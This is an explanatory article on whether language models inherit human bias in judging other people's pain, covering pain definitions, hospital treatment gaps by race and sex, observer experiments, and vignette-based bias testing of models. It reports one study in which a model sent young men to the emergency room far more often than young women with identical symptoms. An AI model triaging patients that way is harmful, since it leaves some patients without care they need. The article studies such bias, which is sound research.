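# Do language models reproduce human bias in judging other people's pain?

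## What it means to judge another person's pain, and how bias is tested

Pain assessment is a judgement by an observer, such as a nurse, doctor, parent or carer, of how much pain another person is in. In hospitals, these judgements affect who gets an analgesic (a painkiller) and how long they wait for it. Researchers compare the observer's rating with the patient's own, known as self-report, and call it underestimation when the observer's rating is lower. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) describe American research in which racial and ethnic minority patients received less pain treatment than White patients in emergency departments, after operations and in cancer care.

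Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on text written by people, including doctors and nurses. Developers are now building these models into tools that suggest treatment and into triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently a clinician must see them. If the training text contains human bias about pain, the models may repeat it with far more patients than any one doctor could treat. Researchers can test for this bias by experiment, which is in one respect easier with a model than with a doctor, because a model can judge the same patient a thousand times without its earlier judgments affecting later ones.

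### Why pain has no objective marker

No instrument can measure pain the way a thermometer measures a fever, partly because pain is defined as an experience. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose definition the World Health Organization has adopted, calls it "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ..." (Raja, Carr and colleagues, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, 2020). The previous definition, from 1979, ended with "or described in terms of such damage", and critics objected that this tied pain to speech. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* (2022) gives the counterexamples of infants and patients with dementia, who can be in pain without being able to describe it.

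Six notes accompany the new definition. According to one, speech is only one of several behaviours that express pain, and inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a person or an animal. Another distinguishes pain from nociception, the activity that a harmful stimulus sets off in the nervous system, and adds that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. During the drafting, the task force consulted the philosopher Peter Singer, who replied in a joint letter with Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea. They objected that the 1979 wording confused what it is to be in pain with how anyone can tell that someone is in pain. Research on bias in pain assessment concerns how people make that judgment.

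Biological measures are of limited help with that. Fillingim, Tanguay-Sabourin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions*, applied machine learning to blood tests, brain and bone scans and genetic data in a study of more than 523,000 people. They scored each prediction by its AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The biological measures reached 0.62 to 0.87 for diagnosed conditions that often hurt, such as gout, but only 0.50 to 0.62 for pain that people simply reported, such as back or knee pain. Adding psychosocial information raised the range for reported pain to between 0.71 and 0.92, but much of that information, such as mood and sleep, is also self-reported. The task was also only to separate people with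 pain from people without it, which is surely easier than distinguishing a pain rating of 5 from an 8.

Brain imaging has done better in the laboratory. According to Larsson and Eriksson (2026), in *Beyond Pain Scores*, one pattern of brain activity predicted with high accuracy the intensity of pain that experimenters had induced. But *From Association to Prediction* (2026), a review of such markers, reports that they generalise poorly to the mixed pains of real patients. Larsson and Eriksson write that, as of October 2026, no single biological marker of pain is in routine clinical use, and they doubt that markers will ever replace the patient's report.

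Clinicians usually ask patients to rate their pain on a numerical scale, where 0 means "no pain" and 10 means the worst, though the wording for 10 varies. In *Pain as bad as you can imagine or extremely severe pain?*, Tin, Austria and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 829 adults with chronic pain to a scale that used one of those two phrases for 10. Average scores barely differed between the two wordings. Scores under "extremely severe pain" correlated somewhat more closely with fatigue, anxiety and depression, which suggests that asking people to imagine the worst pain makes their ratings slightly noisier.

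People also differ in how they turn a feeling into a number. *Assessing how individuals conceptualize numeric pain ratings* (Wiederien, Wang and Frey-Law, 2024) describes an earlier survey in which one cluster of respondents put severe pain at about 5.5 and another put it at about 7.5. This complicates research on bias, because if two groups of patients used the numbers differently, a gap between patients' and observers' ratings could come from how the patients use the scale. Wiederien and colleagues found only tiny and inconsistent differences between men and women. Their data can show little about race, since 93% of the 641 people in their larger sample were White and seven were Black.

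In *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department* (2022), a study using video recordings, physicians' pain scores agreed only moderately with patients' own, and many patients rated their pain higher than the physicians did. The IASP asks, in a note to its definition of pain, that others respect a person's report of pain. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner (2026), in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, reply that respecting a report is different from believing it. A patient may be sure that something in her back is damaged while the clinician finds no sign of damage, and in their view both positions are valid. They would tie the definition to nociception and let the observer determine whether nociception is present.

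That proposal would make the concept more precise for science. It would also make the observer the final judge of another person's pain, when observers' judgement is what bias researchers question. With no agreed bedside test for nociception, the observer would often be guessing. Researchers now measure underestimation by taking self-report as the standard. Comparisons between groups depend on that standard much less. If a doctor's rating drops when only the patient's race changes, at least one of the ratings is wrong, whichever side of this dispute is correct.

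### How much it hurts, what to give, how soon to look

An invented patient, a woman of 42, has had pain under her right ribs for five hours after a heavy meal. She rates it 8 out of 10. A nurse watching her rates it 6, an underestimation of two points. Someone must then choose a drug, perhaps paracetamol or an opioid such as morphine. That choice depends on the pain, but also on her allergies, her other medicines and the prescriber's worries about addiction. Someone must also decide how long she can safely wait. Studies often measure one of these judgements and treat it as evidence of the others, although one can easily change without the others.

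The *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (fifth edition, 2023), used in American triage, sorts patients into five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. For pain rated 7 or more, the nurse should consider level 2 but need not assign it, a rule the handbook says is often misinterpreted. For example, a patient with an injured limb but intact nerves and circulation may rate the pain at 10. The nurse should accept that rating and offer ice, elevation and analgesics, but can still let the patient wait. Severe pain from a kidney stone or a sickle cell crisis, however, belongs in level 2. Australia ties urgency more closely to pain. *Pain levels and triage categories*, a table in the country's triage training kit, pairs very severe pain with category 2, moderately severe pain with category 3, and so on down to minimal pain in category 5. Under a table like that, underestimating a patient's pain can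 by itself lengthen the wait.

Bias can enter at any of these points without affecting the others. *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population*, a review, summarises an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues on White medical students and residents. Those who held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people rated a Black patient's pain lower than a White patient's and recommended worse treatment for the Black patient. Those who rejected the beliefs rated the Black patient's pain higher, but their treatment recommendations did not differ by the patient's race.

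Language models can produce the same kind of split. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) gave three models an identical account of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, varying only the patient's stated age and sex. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended the emergency room for 96.7% of 25-year-old men and 6.7% of 25-year-old women. Its average severity scores, which covered the whole complaint and not just the pain, stayed between 7 and 8 out of 10 for every group of patients. From those scores alone, a researcher would have concluded that the model treated men and women alike. Conversely, prescription data alone don't show how a doctor judged the pain, because a doctor who didn't prescribe an opioid might have thought the pain was mild, or might have believed the patient and feared the drug.

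### What a language model learns, and from whom

A language model is a program that computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. Its calculations use billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of existing text, and a procedure adjusts the numbers slightly each time to make the actual next piece more probable. Developers then tune the model. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answer people prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that the second program scores highly.

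There is reason to expect models to inherit bias from the first stage of training. If clinical notes, textbooks and online discussions more often pair Black patients' pain with doubt or weaker drugs, a model has to learn that association to predict such text well. There is some evidence that this happens. Young and Matthews cite work with Q-Pain, a set of written pain cases, in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended treatment at different rates for different combinations of race and gender. Both models came before this kind of tuning became standard.

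It is just as reasonable to expect tuning to reduce the bias, because people who rate answers will tend to reject one that visibly treats a patient worse for being Black. Tuning could also overcorrect. A preference score rewards sensitivity about race without fixing how much is enough, so a tuned model might rate a Black patient's pain higher than a White patient's. Young and Matthews raise a subtler worry, that a model may answer carefully when the case states the patient's race but fall back on old associations when race is only implied. Some of the people who give feedback may also share the beliefs that Hoffman and colleagues found among medical trainees. Argument alone does not settle which of these effects is strongest.

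### A test, worked through

Most of the experiments use vignettes, short written cases that a person or a model judges. A vignette of the invented patient would read: "A 42-year-old White woman. Five hours of pain under the right ribs after a meal. Has vomited once. Lies curled on her side." The researcher asks the model to rate her pain from 0 to 10, then asks whether it would give her an opioid and how soon a doctor should see her. The researcher then changes only "White" to "Black" and asks again. Unlike hospital records, this counterfactual test compares patients who differ only in their stated race. Real Black and White patients also differ in their illnesses, their insurance and the hospitals they can reach.

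The vignette leaves out the woman's own rating of 8 out of 10. Young and Matthews included such ratings in a pilot and found that the models' answers anchored on them. They replaced the ratings with observed behaviour, such as pacing or guarding a limb, and then asked the models for "your assessment of the patient's true pain".

Differences in a model's answers are harder to interpret when the patient's sex is swapped than when race is. Gallstones, a likely cause in this case, are more common in women, so a model could reasonably suggest different investigations for a man. The models in Wong's experiment also leaned towards a diagnosis that is more common in young women, but Wong objects that the symptoms needed urgent attention under any of the likely diagnoses. A difference between paired answers is evidence of bias only if there is an argument that the changed detail should not have mattered.

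An explicit label such as "a White woman" states race and sex directly, while a name cue only suggests them. In the name version of their cases, Young and Matthews replaced the label with a name and an age, using names such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. This addresses the worry about guarded answers, but a name can also suggest a generation or a social class, so they used at least two names for each group. They also cite Tonneau and colleagues' analysis of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped.

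Models usually pick their words partly at random, so one pair of answers proves little. Suppose the researcher runs the two versions of the invented case 100 times each, pairs the runs, and gets these answers to the question about the opioid:

| | Black patient: opioid | Black patient: no opioid |
|---|---|---|
| **White patient: opioid** | 30 pairs | 30 pairs |
| **White patient: no opioid** | 20 pairs | 20 pairs |

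The flip rate is the share of pairs in which changing the patient's identity changes the answer. Here it is 30 plus 20 out of 100, or 50%. Random variation between runs accounts for nearly all of these flips. The model gives the White patient an opioid in only 60% of runs, so two runs of the identical White version would disagree about 48% of the time. This 48% is the noise floor.

Thirty pairs went against the Black patient and 20 went in her favour. If chance alone decided the direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five, so 100 pairs are too few to settle whether the model is biased. With 1,000 pairs in the same proportions, it would occur about once in 100,000 times. Even that result would cover only one case of abdominal pain, and the researcher would need many different cases to draw conclusions about pain in general. A weak result also doesn't show that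 the model is fair. To test for that, researchers use an equivalence test to check whether any difference is small enough to count as none.

Many studies, especially of hospital records, report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The White patient's odds of getting an opioid are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the Black patient's are 50 to 50, or 1. Dividing the Black patient's odds by the White patient's gives an odds ratio of 0.67, where 1 would mean no difference. The Black patient's odds are therefore a third lower, but the chance of getting an opioid is only one sixth lower, at 50% rather than 60%. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the chances only when the event is rare.

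The same 100 pairs might show an average pain rating of 6 for both women. The model would then pass a test for racial bias in pain assessment, but it might still tend to recommend fewer opioids for one of them. It would also have rated both women's pain two points lower than the patient herself reported.

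## Hospital records: who is treated for pain

Doctors and nurses tend to rate pain lower than patients do, whoever the patient is. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, emergency physicians rated the pain of 77 patients at 6.3 out of 10 on average, while the patients rated it at 7.0. The physicians' rating was lower than the patient's in 70% of cases, higher in 17% and equal in 13%. The gap was larger in *Agreement of pain assessment between nurses and patients in the Emergency Department*, where 100 patients at triage rated their pain at 9.1 on average and nurses rated it at 7.6.

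Part of that gap arises because a nurse cannot overrate a patient who has already said 10, so random errors near the top of the scale pull the nurses' average down. But the nurses' ratings were still 1.4 points too low in the treatment area, where the patients averaged 7.4 and nurses had more room to overestimate. Most other comparisons, large and small, also find underestimation, and it tends to grow as pain gets worse.

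This would matter even if it affected all patients equally. Hospital records can show whether some groups get less pain treatment than others, but they give only indirect evidence of how anyone judged those patients' pain.

### Race

Most of this research is American. *Does ethnicity affect pain management for people with advanced disease?*, a review covering several English-speaking countries, found 18 papers on ethnicity and pain medication, 17 of them from the United States.

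*Time to take stock* (2012), a meta-analysis by Meghani and colleagues, pooled the results of twenty years of American studies. For pain that did not come from injury or surgery, the odds of receiving an opioid were 34% lower for Black patients and 30% lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients. After injury or surgery, Hispanic patients were about as likely as White patients to receive opioids, but Black patients were still less likely to receive them. The researchers found no sign that the gap was closing.

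*Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescribing in the United States* (Hirani, Benkli and colleagues, 2024) updated that work and found odds ratios of 0.83 for Black patients and 0.80 for Hispanic patients. These figures can't be compared with the earlier ones to judge whether the gap has narrowed, because they mix all kinds of pain, include the 2012 result as a data point, and contain no patients treated after 2016. Results also varied across the underlying studies. Black patients received fewer opioids in seven of the 15 patient groups and more in one, with no clear difference in the other seven. For analgesics of any kind, the odds ratio was 0.87, with a margin of error from 0.68 to 1.11, so there may be no gap.

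Emergency departments also show a clear racial gap in opioid treatment and a smaller or absent gap in painkillers overall. In *White patients more likely than Black patients to be given opioid medication* (The Conversation, 2023), researchers report on more than 200,000 American emergency visits between 1999 and 2020. Black patients were 25% more likely than White patients to receive only non-opioid painkillers such as ibuprofen, although the type and severity of pain did not differ significantly between the two groups.

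Broad comparisons like this can mislead because people without a regular doctor may go to an emergency department with milder complaints, and in the United States they are more often Black or Hispanic. *Racial Disparities in Pain Management of Children With Appendicitis in Emergency Departments* (Goyal, Kuppermann and colleagues, 2015) avoids much of this problem by studying only appendicitis, which is painful and usually needs surgery. It uses national survey data on emergency visits from 2003 to 2010 by patients aged 21 or under. Black and White patients received some kind of analgesic at similar rates (55% and 57%), but only 21% of Black patients received opioids, compared with 43% of White patients. Since recorded pain scores did not differ by race, Goyal and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have recognised the pain equally but reacted to it differently.

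Their exact figures deserve little weight, because only about 9% of the patients were Black and the margin of error on that 21% runs from 5% to 36%. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pain Management of Children With Limb Fractures* gives a firmer estimate from the records of a Boston children's hospital, which cover 8,347 children with broken limbs and 4,780 with suspected appendicitis. After adjustment for pain score and other details of the visit, Black children's odds of receiving an opioid were 39% lower than White children's for fractures and 25% lower for suspected appendicitis. But Black and Hispanic children with fractures were more likely than White children to receive some kind of painkiller, which suggests that their doctors saw they were in pain and more often chose a weaker drug.

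For fractures, this gap may since have closed in some hospitals. Jehle, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures*, searched the records of 57 American healthcare organisations for Black and White emergency patients with broken arms or legs, whom they matched by age and sex. They then counted how many received an opioid by the following day:

| Period | Black patients | White patients |
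|---|---|---|
| 2003–2008 | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| 2008–2013 | 19.5% | 24.6% |
| 2013–2018 | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| 2018–2023 | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| 2021–2023 only | 45.0% | 44.8% |

The organisations are mostly teaching hospitals and their satellites, which may not be typical. Flint (2025), in *Disparity in pain medication prescribing persists*, cites a study by Day and colleagues, who used the same national survey as Goyal and found that doctors still prescribed less pain medication to non-White patients with injuries. Day's data end in the late 2010s, so both findings could be correct.

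Jehle and colleagues also counted any dose of an opioid as treatment, however small, which can hide differences in dose. In *Longitudinal Pain Medication Use Among US Older Adults After a Hip Fracture*, 84% of White patients and 83% of Black patients obtained some pain medication. But Healio's *Analysis of opioid prescribing patterns reveals racial disparities* (2024) reports that Hayes and colleagues looked at doses in Medicare claims from 2012 to 2018 and found that Black and Asian patients had received significantly less opioid after a hip fracture than White patients.

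### Sex

*Gender disparity in analgesic treatment of emergency department patients* (Chen, Shofer and colleagues, 2008) compared the treatment of men and women among 981 adults who came to one American emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Men and women reported similar pain on average. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, 60% of the women and 67% of the men received an analgesic, and 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. After adjustment for age, race, triage level and pain score, women were still 13% to 25% less likely to receive an opioid. Women also waited longer for pain relief, a median of 65 minutes compared with 49 for men.

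Guzikevits and colleagues, in *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (2024), analyzed 21,851 discharge notes from emergency departments in Israel and the United States. In the Israeli records, 38% of women and 47% of men received a prescription for pain relief. The American figures were 26% and 31%, according to King's College London's *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men* (2024). Male and female doctors both prescribed pain relief less often to women, and the gap remained after adjusting for the patients' own pain scores. Nurses were also 10% less likely to record a woman's pain score than a man's.

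The largest recent study, a German paper titled *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* (Schmidt, Busch and colleagues, 2026), examined 106,888 air-ambulance cases from 2012 to 2025. Women and men had the same average pain score when the crew arrived (4.94), but 50.0% of women received an opioid, compared with 57.1% of men. Women's odds of receiving one were therefore about 25% lower. However, the men more often had injuries, and their conditions were more serious on average. After adjustment for these differences, age and the doctor's sex, women's odds were only about 10% lower, so most of the raw gap came from differences between the cases.

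Adjusting for differences between patients can reverse a result. *Sex Disparities in Opioid Prescription and Administration on a Hospital Medicine Service* found that women on the general wards of one American hospital received more opioids than men. The women also reported more pain, and more of them had cancer or already took opioids. Once the researchers accounted for such differences, women were less likely than comparable men to receive an opioid.

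The difference between women's and men's waits for pain relief varies by age and complaint. In *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department*, women waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for a first dose of pain relief, the same difference Chen and colleagues had found. *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing*, which covers emergency patients with all kinds of pain, reports that women's adjusted wait was 13% longer than men's overall, but finds no difference between younger women and younger men.

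Some studies find no gap between women and men, or a gap in women's favor. *Gender Differences in Pain Management*, an analysis of 1,966 emergency patients, finds no significant difference in timing, choice of opioid or number of doses. In *Variations in Prehospital Analgesic Use Based on Pain Etiology*, women with suspected fractures received pain relief before reaching hospital more often than men did. On balance, women probably receive somewhat less pain relief than men in comparable condition, though not in every setting.

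### Newborns and people with dementia

Until the 1980s, surgeons commonly operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia, often after giving a drug that paralysed the baby's muscles. Many doctors believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature for pain. Others feared that a full anaesthetic would kill a fragile baby. In 1987 Anand and Hickey reviewed the evidence in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and argued that newborns have the nerve pathways needed for pain and respond to surgery with hormonal and circulatory changes similar to those in adults.

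In a small randomised trial published the same year, Anand and other colleagues studied sixteen premature babies who needed an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. All received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, and half also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The babies without fentanyl had much larger surges of stress hormones and more complications afterwards. A paralysed baby can't cry or pull away, so the surgeon would have seen little difference between the two groups during the operation. Doctors had been relying on a theory about which patients could feel pain, and the paralysing drug suppressed the behaviour that might have shown them the theory was wrong.

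People with advanced dementia often cannot report pain either. In 2000, Morrison and Siu compared 38 hip-fracture patients who had advanced dementia with 59 who were cognitively intact. The patients with dementia received a third as much opioid. Even the larger dose was often too small, since more than 40% of the cognitively intact patients described their pain as severe or very severe. Unless dementia greatly reduces the pain of a broken hip, many of the patients with dementia probably received too little treatment for severe pain.

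The problem has continued. *Understanding Risks in the Care of People With Dementia*, a review of hospital care, cites Jensen-Dahm and colleagues, who also found that patients with dementia received much lower opioid doses after surgery, particularly after hip fractures. It also cites Fry and colleagues, who found that older emergency patients with cognitive impairment often waited twice as long for pain relief as those without it. Some caution about dosage is reasonable because opioids can cause confusion, but that doesn't excuse failing to look for pain. Timmons and colleagues, also cited in the review, found that staff had neither asked about pain nor formally assessed it in nearly a quarter of patients with dementia.

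### Other explanations for the gaps

If Black and White patients attend different hospitals, a national gap in treatment could arise without any doctor treating two patients differently. One way to check is to compare patients of the same doctor, as a study of 274,771 older Americans with new low back pain did (abstract reproduced by Legacy Health, 2025). On average, 11.5% of White patients received an opioid within a year, and the same doctor was 1.5 percentage points less likely to prescribe one to a Black patient. Where a patient lives also seems to matter. In *Distribution of opioid analgesics by community racial/ethnic and socioeconomic profiles, 2011-2021* (2025), fewer opioids reached mostly non-White communities than mostly White ones, at every level of deprivation.

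Records also contain little information about what patients wanted. Some patients decline strong drugs, and Goyal and colleagues could not test whether Black families did so more often. A doctor may also have a good reason to avoid opioids that is missing from the data, such as a history of addiction that the patient mentioned in conversation. Fear of side effects is a weaker explanation for the gap between men and women. Schmidt and colleagues cite evidence that sex alone does not significantly change the risk that an opioid will interrupt breathing.

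These omissions could make bias look larger than it is, but statistical adjustment can make it look smaller. Chen and Goyal both adjusted for triage level, which is a nurse's judgement. If nurses place women in less urgent categories because they doubt the women's pain, comparing men and women within the same category removes some of that bias from the results. Adjusting for pain scores causes a related problem when nurses record women's scores less often, because the analysis leaves out patients without scores.

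A language model trained to predict prescriptions from these records would learn the gap whether it arose because doctors disbelieved patients, pharmacies lacked the drugs or patients declined them.

### Were some patients spared?

American doctors prescribed opioids too freely for years, and many of their patients became addicted. Groups who received fewer opioids may well have been better off when the treatment was months of pills for a bad back. More opioids do not always mean better treatment. OR Manager (2024) reports that, in a study of 2,942 intensive-care patients after surgery, Black patients were 74% more likely than White patients to receive oral opioids on top of intravenous ones, but 29% less likely to receive a combination of four pain medicines. Black patients also do not consistently receive fewer opioids. *Discrepancies in opioid prescription and comorbidity burden in chronic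 low back pain* (2025) links being Black to higher opioid prescribing.

The argument is much weaker for a child with appendicitis, who needs relief for a few hours in hospital before an operation. It is weakest for dying people, for whom long-term addiction is hardly a concern. Yet Black and Hispanic Americans with terminal cancer received lower daily doses of opioids than White patients, according to the National Cancer Institute. *Ethnic disparities in opioid prescribing for cancer pain*, which covers 232,329 British adults with cancer, shows a similar difference. In the last three months of life, the rate of opioid prescriptions was 9% lower for Black patients and 7% lower for South Asian patients than for White patients. Both groups were also more likely to make repeated emergency visits, which may be a sign of uncontrolled pain.

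Patients who avoid opioids benefit only if something else relieves their pain. Some did receive a substitute, like the Black children in Boston who got weaker drugs for their fractures, but others did not. *Racial Disparities in Opioid Analgesia Administration Among Adult Emergency Department Patients* finds that Black patients with abdominal pain were less likely than White patients to receive either opioids or non-opioids. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pharmacologic and Non‐Pharmacologic Pain Management* finds that among older American cancer survivors, Black and Latino patients also received less non-drug treatment.

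## Experiments on people who rate other people's pain

Gaps in treatment may begin with how observers judge pain, so psychologists have run experiments in which people rate patients who are alike in most ways except race, sex or age. They have proposed four main explanations for biased ratings. Observers may hold false beliefs about other people's bodies, assume that a hard life makes people tough, distrust what some patients say or show, or misread some faces. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about a language model that has only text to work from.

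### False beliefs about biology

In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) gave medical students and residents (doctors still in training) two invented cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. Their main analysis covers 222 White American trainees who were native English speakers. Each trainee read one case about a Black patient and one about a White patient, with race indicated by a name such as Darnell or Connor and stated in the notes. The researchers varied which patient had which condition. Trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and wrote down the medicine they would recommend. The researchers counted a recommendation as accurate if it included an opioid, because for each case at least eight of ten experienced physicians had said they would prescribe one.

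The trainees then rated 15 statements about biological differences between Black and White people from 1 ("definitely untrue") to 6 ("definitely true"). Eleven of the statements were false, and each trainee's average rating of those eleven measured their false belief. The table shows how many people called four of them possibly, probably or definitely true. The lay sample comes from a separate study of White adults.

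| False statement about Black people, compared with White people | Lay adults (92) | First-year students (63) | Second-year students (72) | Third-year students (59) | Residents (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their skin is thicker | 58% | 40% | 42% | 22% | 25% |
| Their blood clots more quickly | 39% | 29% | 17% | 3% | 4% |
| They age more slowly | 23% | 21% | 28% | 12% | 14% |
| Their nerve endings are less sensitive | 20% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 4% |

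Hoffman and colleagues found no significant effect of the patient's race on the pain ratings until they took the trainees' false beliefs into account. Trainees with a high false-belief score (one standard deviation above the mean) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's, and were 15 percentage points less likely to recommend an accurate treatment for the Black patient. Trainees with a low score (one standard deviation below the mean) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and their treatment recommendations did not differ significantly between the two patients.

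Trainees with high scores gave an average answer of about 2.7 on the six-point scale, which is closest to "possibly untrue", so the comparison is largely between trainees who firmly rejected the statements and trainees who were less sure. Few of them accepted the statement about nerve endings, the only one of the eleven that bears directly on pain. The score may partly measure a vaguer idea that Black people are physically tough.

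Ratings of the Black patient hardly changed with the trainee's beliefs. Unexpectedly, the gap arose mainly because trainees with more false beliefs gave the White patient higher ratings. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that these trainees may have felt extra sympathy for a member of their own group. Trainees who rated the Black patient higher may have been compensating for disparities they had heard about, or reasoning from evidence that Black patients report more pain. The 106 trainees who were not White showed no such effect in either ratings or treatment.

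The researchers measured beliefs but did not try to change them, so the experiment can't show that the beliefs caused the ratings. The treatment result is the weaker of the two and narrowly misses statistical significance under some standard analyses.

If beliefs like these drive a language model's answers, the model should rate a Black patient's pain lower than a White patient's whenever the case states the patient's race, and models that accept more of the false statements should show a larger gap. The trainees' results also suggest that a model that rejects every false statement might rate the Black patient's pain higher. Researchers have since used Hoffman's design to test language models.

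### Hardship and status

People may also think that a hard life toughens a person. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) tested this idea in the last two of its six experiments, after establishing a racial gap in pain ratings. In most of the experiments, participants rated how much 18 events, such as a paper cut or a hand slammed in a car door, would hurt them. They then saw a photograph of a Black or a White stranger and rated how much the same events would hurt that person.

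In the first experiment, 240 White Americans gave the Black stranger lower pain ratings. The gap was about half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call moderate. Neither questionnaires about racial attitudes nor a reaction-time test of unconscious attitudes predicted which participants would show it. The second and third experiments found gaps in the same direction among 35 Black Americans and among 43 nurses and nursing students. Because Black participants also showed the bias, dislike of another race does not explain it well.

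In the fourth experiment, the researchers blended a Black face and a White face into one image and told some participants that the person was Black and others that the person was White. Participants gave lower ratings when told the person was Black. Of the six experiments, this one is the closest to a test of a language model, which would receive the same label but no photograph.

In the fifth experiment, Trawalter and colleagues also asked 104 participants how privileged the stranger was and how hard the stranger's life had been. Participants assumed the Black stranger had had a harder life, and those who assumed more hardship expected less pain. Once the researchers accounted for assumed hardship, race no longer predicted the pain ratings. In the sixth experiment, 245 participants imagined that the person in the photograph was their subordinate, equal or boss at work, then rated how much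 it would hurt that person to staple their hand by accident. Participants expected the boss to feel more pain than the subordinate, whether the person was Black or White.

Trawalter and colleagues conclude from these results that the bias comes from perceived status rather than race itself. The sixth experiment shows that status can change ratings when race stays the same, but it is less clear that status explains the whole racial gap. Participants in the fifth experiment who already thought of the stranger as tough might have inferred a hard life from that, and the racial gap in that experiment was only borderline significant (p = 0.06).

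Some of the other results are fragile too. The researchers excluded 13 people from the nursing experiment for guessing its purpose, and the gap is no longer significant when they are included. Four of the six experiments give a clear result only after the researchers adjusted for how much pain the participants thought they would feel in the same events. All six also concern imagined injuries, and a nurse who expects a stranger to be tough might still recognise pain in a patient who is groaning.

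In the same paper, Trawalter and colleagues also analyzed injury reports from two seasons of American professional football. Teams rated injured Black players as slightly more likely to play the next game than White players with the same type of injury, position and experience. There was no such difference for concussions, which teams had to assess with standard tests. But the researchers acknowledge that Black players may have been more willing to play hurt.

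If a model has learned to associate hardship with toughness, it should give lower pain ratings to any patient described as poor or low in status, including a White cleaner or farm labourer. Describing a Black patient as a company director should then shrink or remove the racial gap. A test that used only names as cues could not separate this bias from racial bias.

### Doubting the patient

An observer may accept that two people would feel the same injury equally and still believe only one of them when they report pain. Such doubt is easiest when nothing else confirms the pain. Hirsh, Hollingshead and colleagues (2015) therefore varied both the patients' race and the strength of the evidence in *The interaction of patient race, provider bias, and clinical ambiguity*. They showed 129 residents and fellows twelve computer-generated patients, each with a video of the face and a written case.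 All the patients reported severe pain (7 to 9 out of 10). In the clear cases, an X-ray confirmed a broken bone and the face showed strong pain. In the ambiguous cases, the patient had hurt his back while lifting, the examination found little, and the face showed only mild pain.

Overall, the patient's race made no difference to doctors' pain ratings or to whether they prescribed opioids. Hirsh and colleagues had expected doctors to prescribe fewer opioids to Black patients, especially in ambiguous cases. In those cases, doctors instead rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients' and were more likely to give them opioids, while in clear cases the reverse was true. The strength of the evidence mattered much more for White patients than for Black patients. The researchers note that this could mean doctors paid less attention to the details of Black patients' cases, or that they treated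 Black patients more consistently.

In separate analyses of each of the 129 doctors, 12 gave pain ratings that depended on the patient's race at a lenient threshold (p < 0.10), and eight of those 12 gave Black patients the higher ratings. Chance alone would produce about 13 such results. By contrast, ambiguity affected the pain ratings of 97 doctors. On a reaction-time test, the doctors on average showed a moderate to strong unconscious preference for White people, but a doctor's score did not predict any of the decisions.

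Time pressure might change how a patient's race affects pain treatment. Hirsh and colleagues describe an experiment by Burgess and others in which male physicians under a heavy mental load were less likely to prescribe opioids to Black patients than to White ones. Under a light load, they were more likely to prescribe them to Black patients, as female physicians were under either load. A language model does not get tired or hurried, but its training text may include decisions made by tired or hurried doctors.

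A more common explanation for bias against women is that people doubt their pain. *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management* reviews research on clinicians. Most of the relevant studies found that clinicians were more likely to see women's pain as exaggerated, emotional or less credible, particularly when it had no visible cause, though one study found the opposite.

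Zhang, Losin and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Biases in Estimation of Others' Pain*, tested how such beliefs affect ratings of real patients. They used six-second videos of people with shoulder pain moving their arms. The video archive also contained each patient's self-reported pain and a measurement of how strongly their face expressed pain. In the first experiment, 50 volunteers gave women and men almost the same average ratings, 34 and 33 out of 100. When the analysis adjusted for self-report and facial expression, the volunteers rated the women's pain 2.2 points lower than the men's. A second experiment, with 197 people and more patients from the archive, found a gap of 2.7 points.

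Male and female observers showed the same bias. It was larger among people who believed more strongly that women are readier than men to report pain, though it remained after the researchers accounted for that belief. An observer with this belief may assume that a woman's grimace shows less pain than a man's. The bias did not appear in the dose of painkiller that participants recommended. But when they had to choose between painkillers and psychotherapy, they chose psychotherapy for 42% of the women and 38% of the men.

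The gap of two or three points out of 100 is small and comes from videos of only 25 patients, so particular features of the women's and men's faces could have produced it. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that more studies have found observers rating women's pain higher than men's, though they suspect that many of those studies failed to adjust for expression. In *The relationship between different facets of empathy, pain perception and compassion fatigue*, about 1,200 physicians also gave female patients slightly higher ratings than male ones, and the difference came mainly from female physicians.

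A model could learn distrust from text in which doctors write that a patient "claims" to be in pain or seems anxious. If so, it should favour men most when a case depends on the patient's own word, and treat the sexes alike when an X-ray shows a fracture. Vignettes that leave out the patient's self-report, like the main cases of Young and Matthews, can show whether a model discounts a patient's behaviour, but not whether it would discount a woman's report that her pain is 8 out of 10.

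### The same child, described as a boy or a girl

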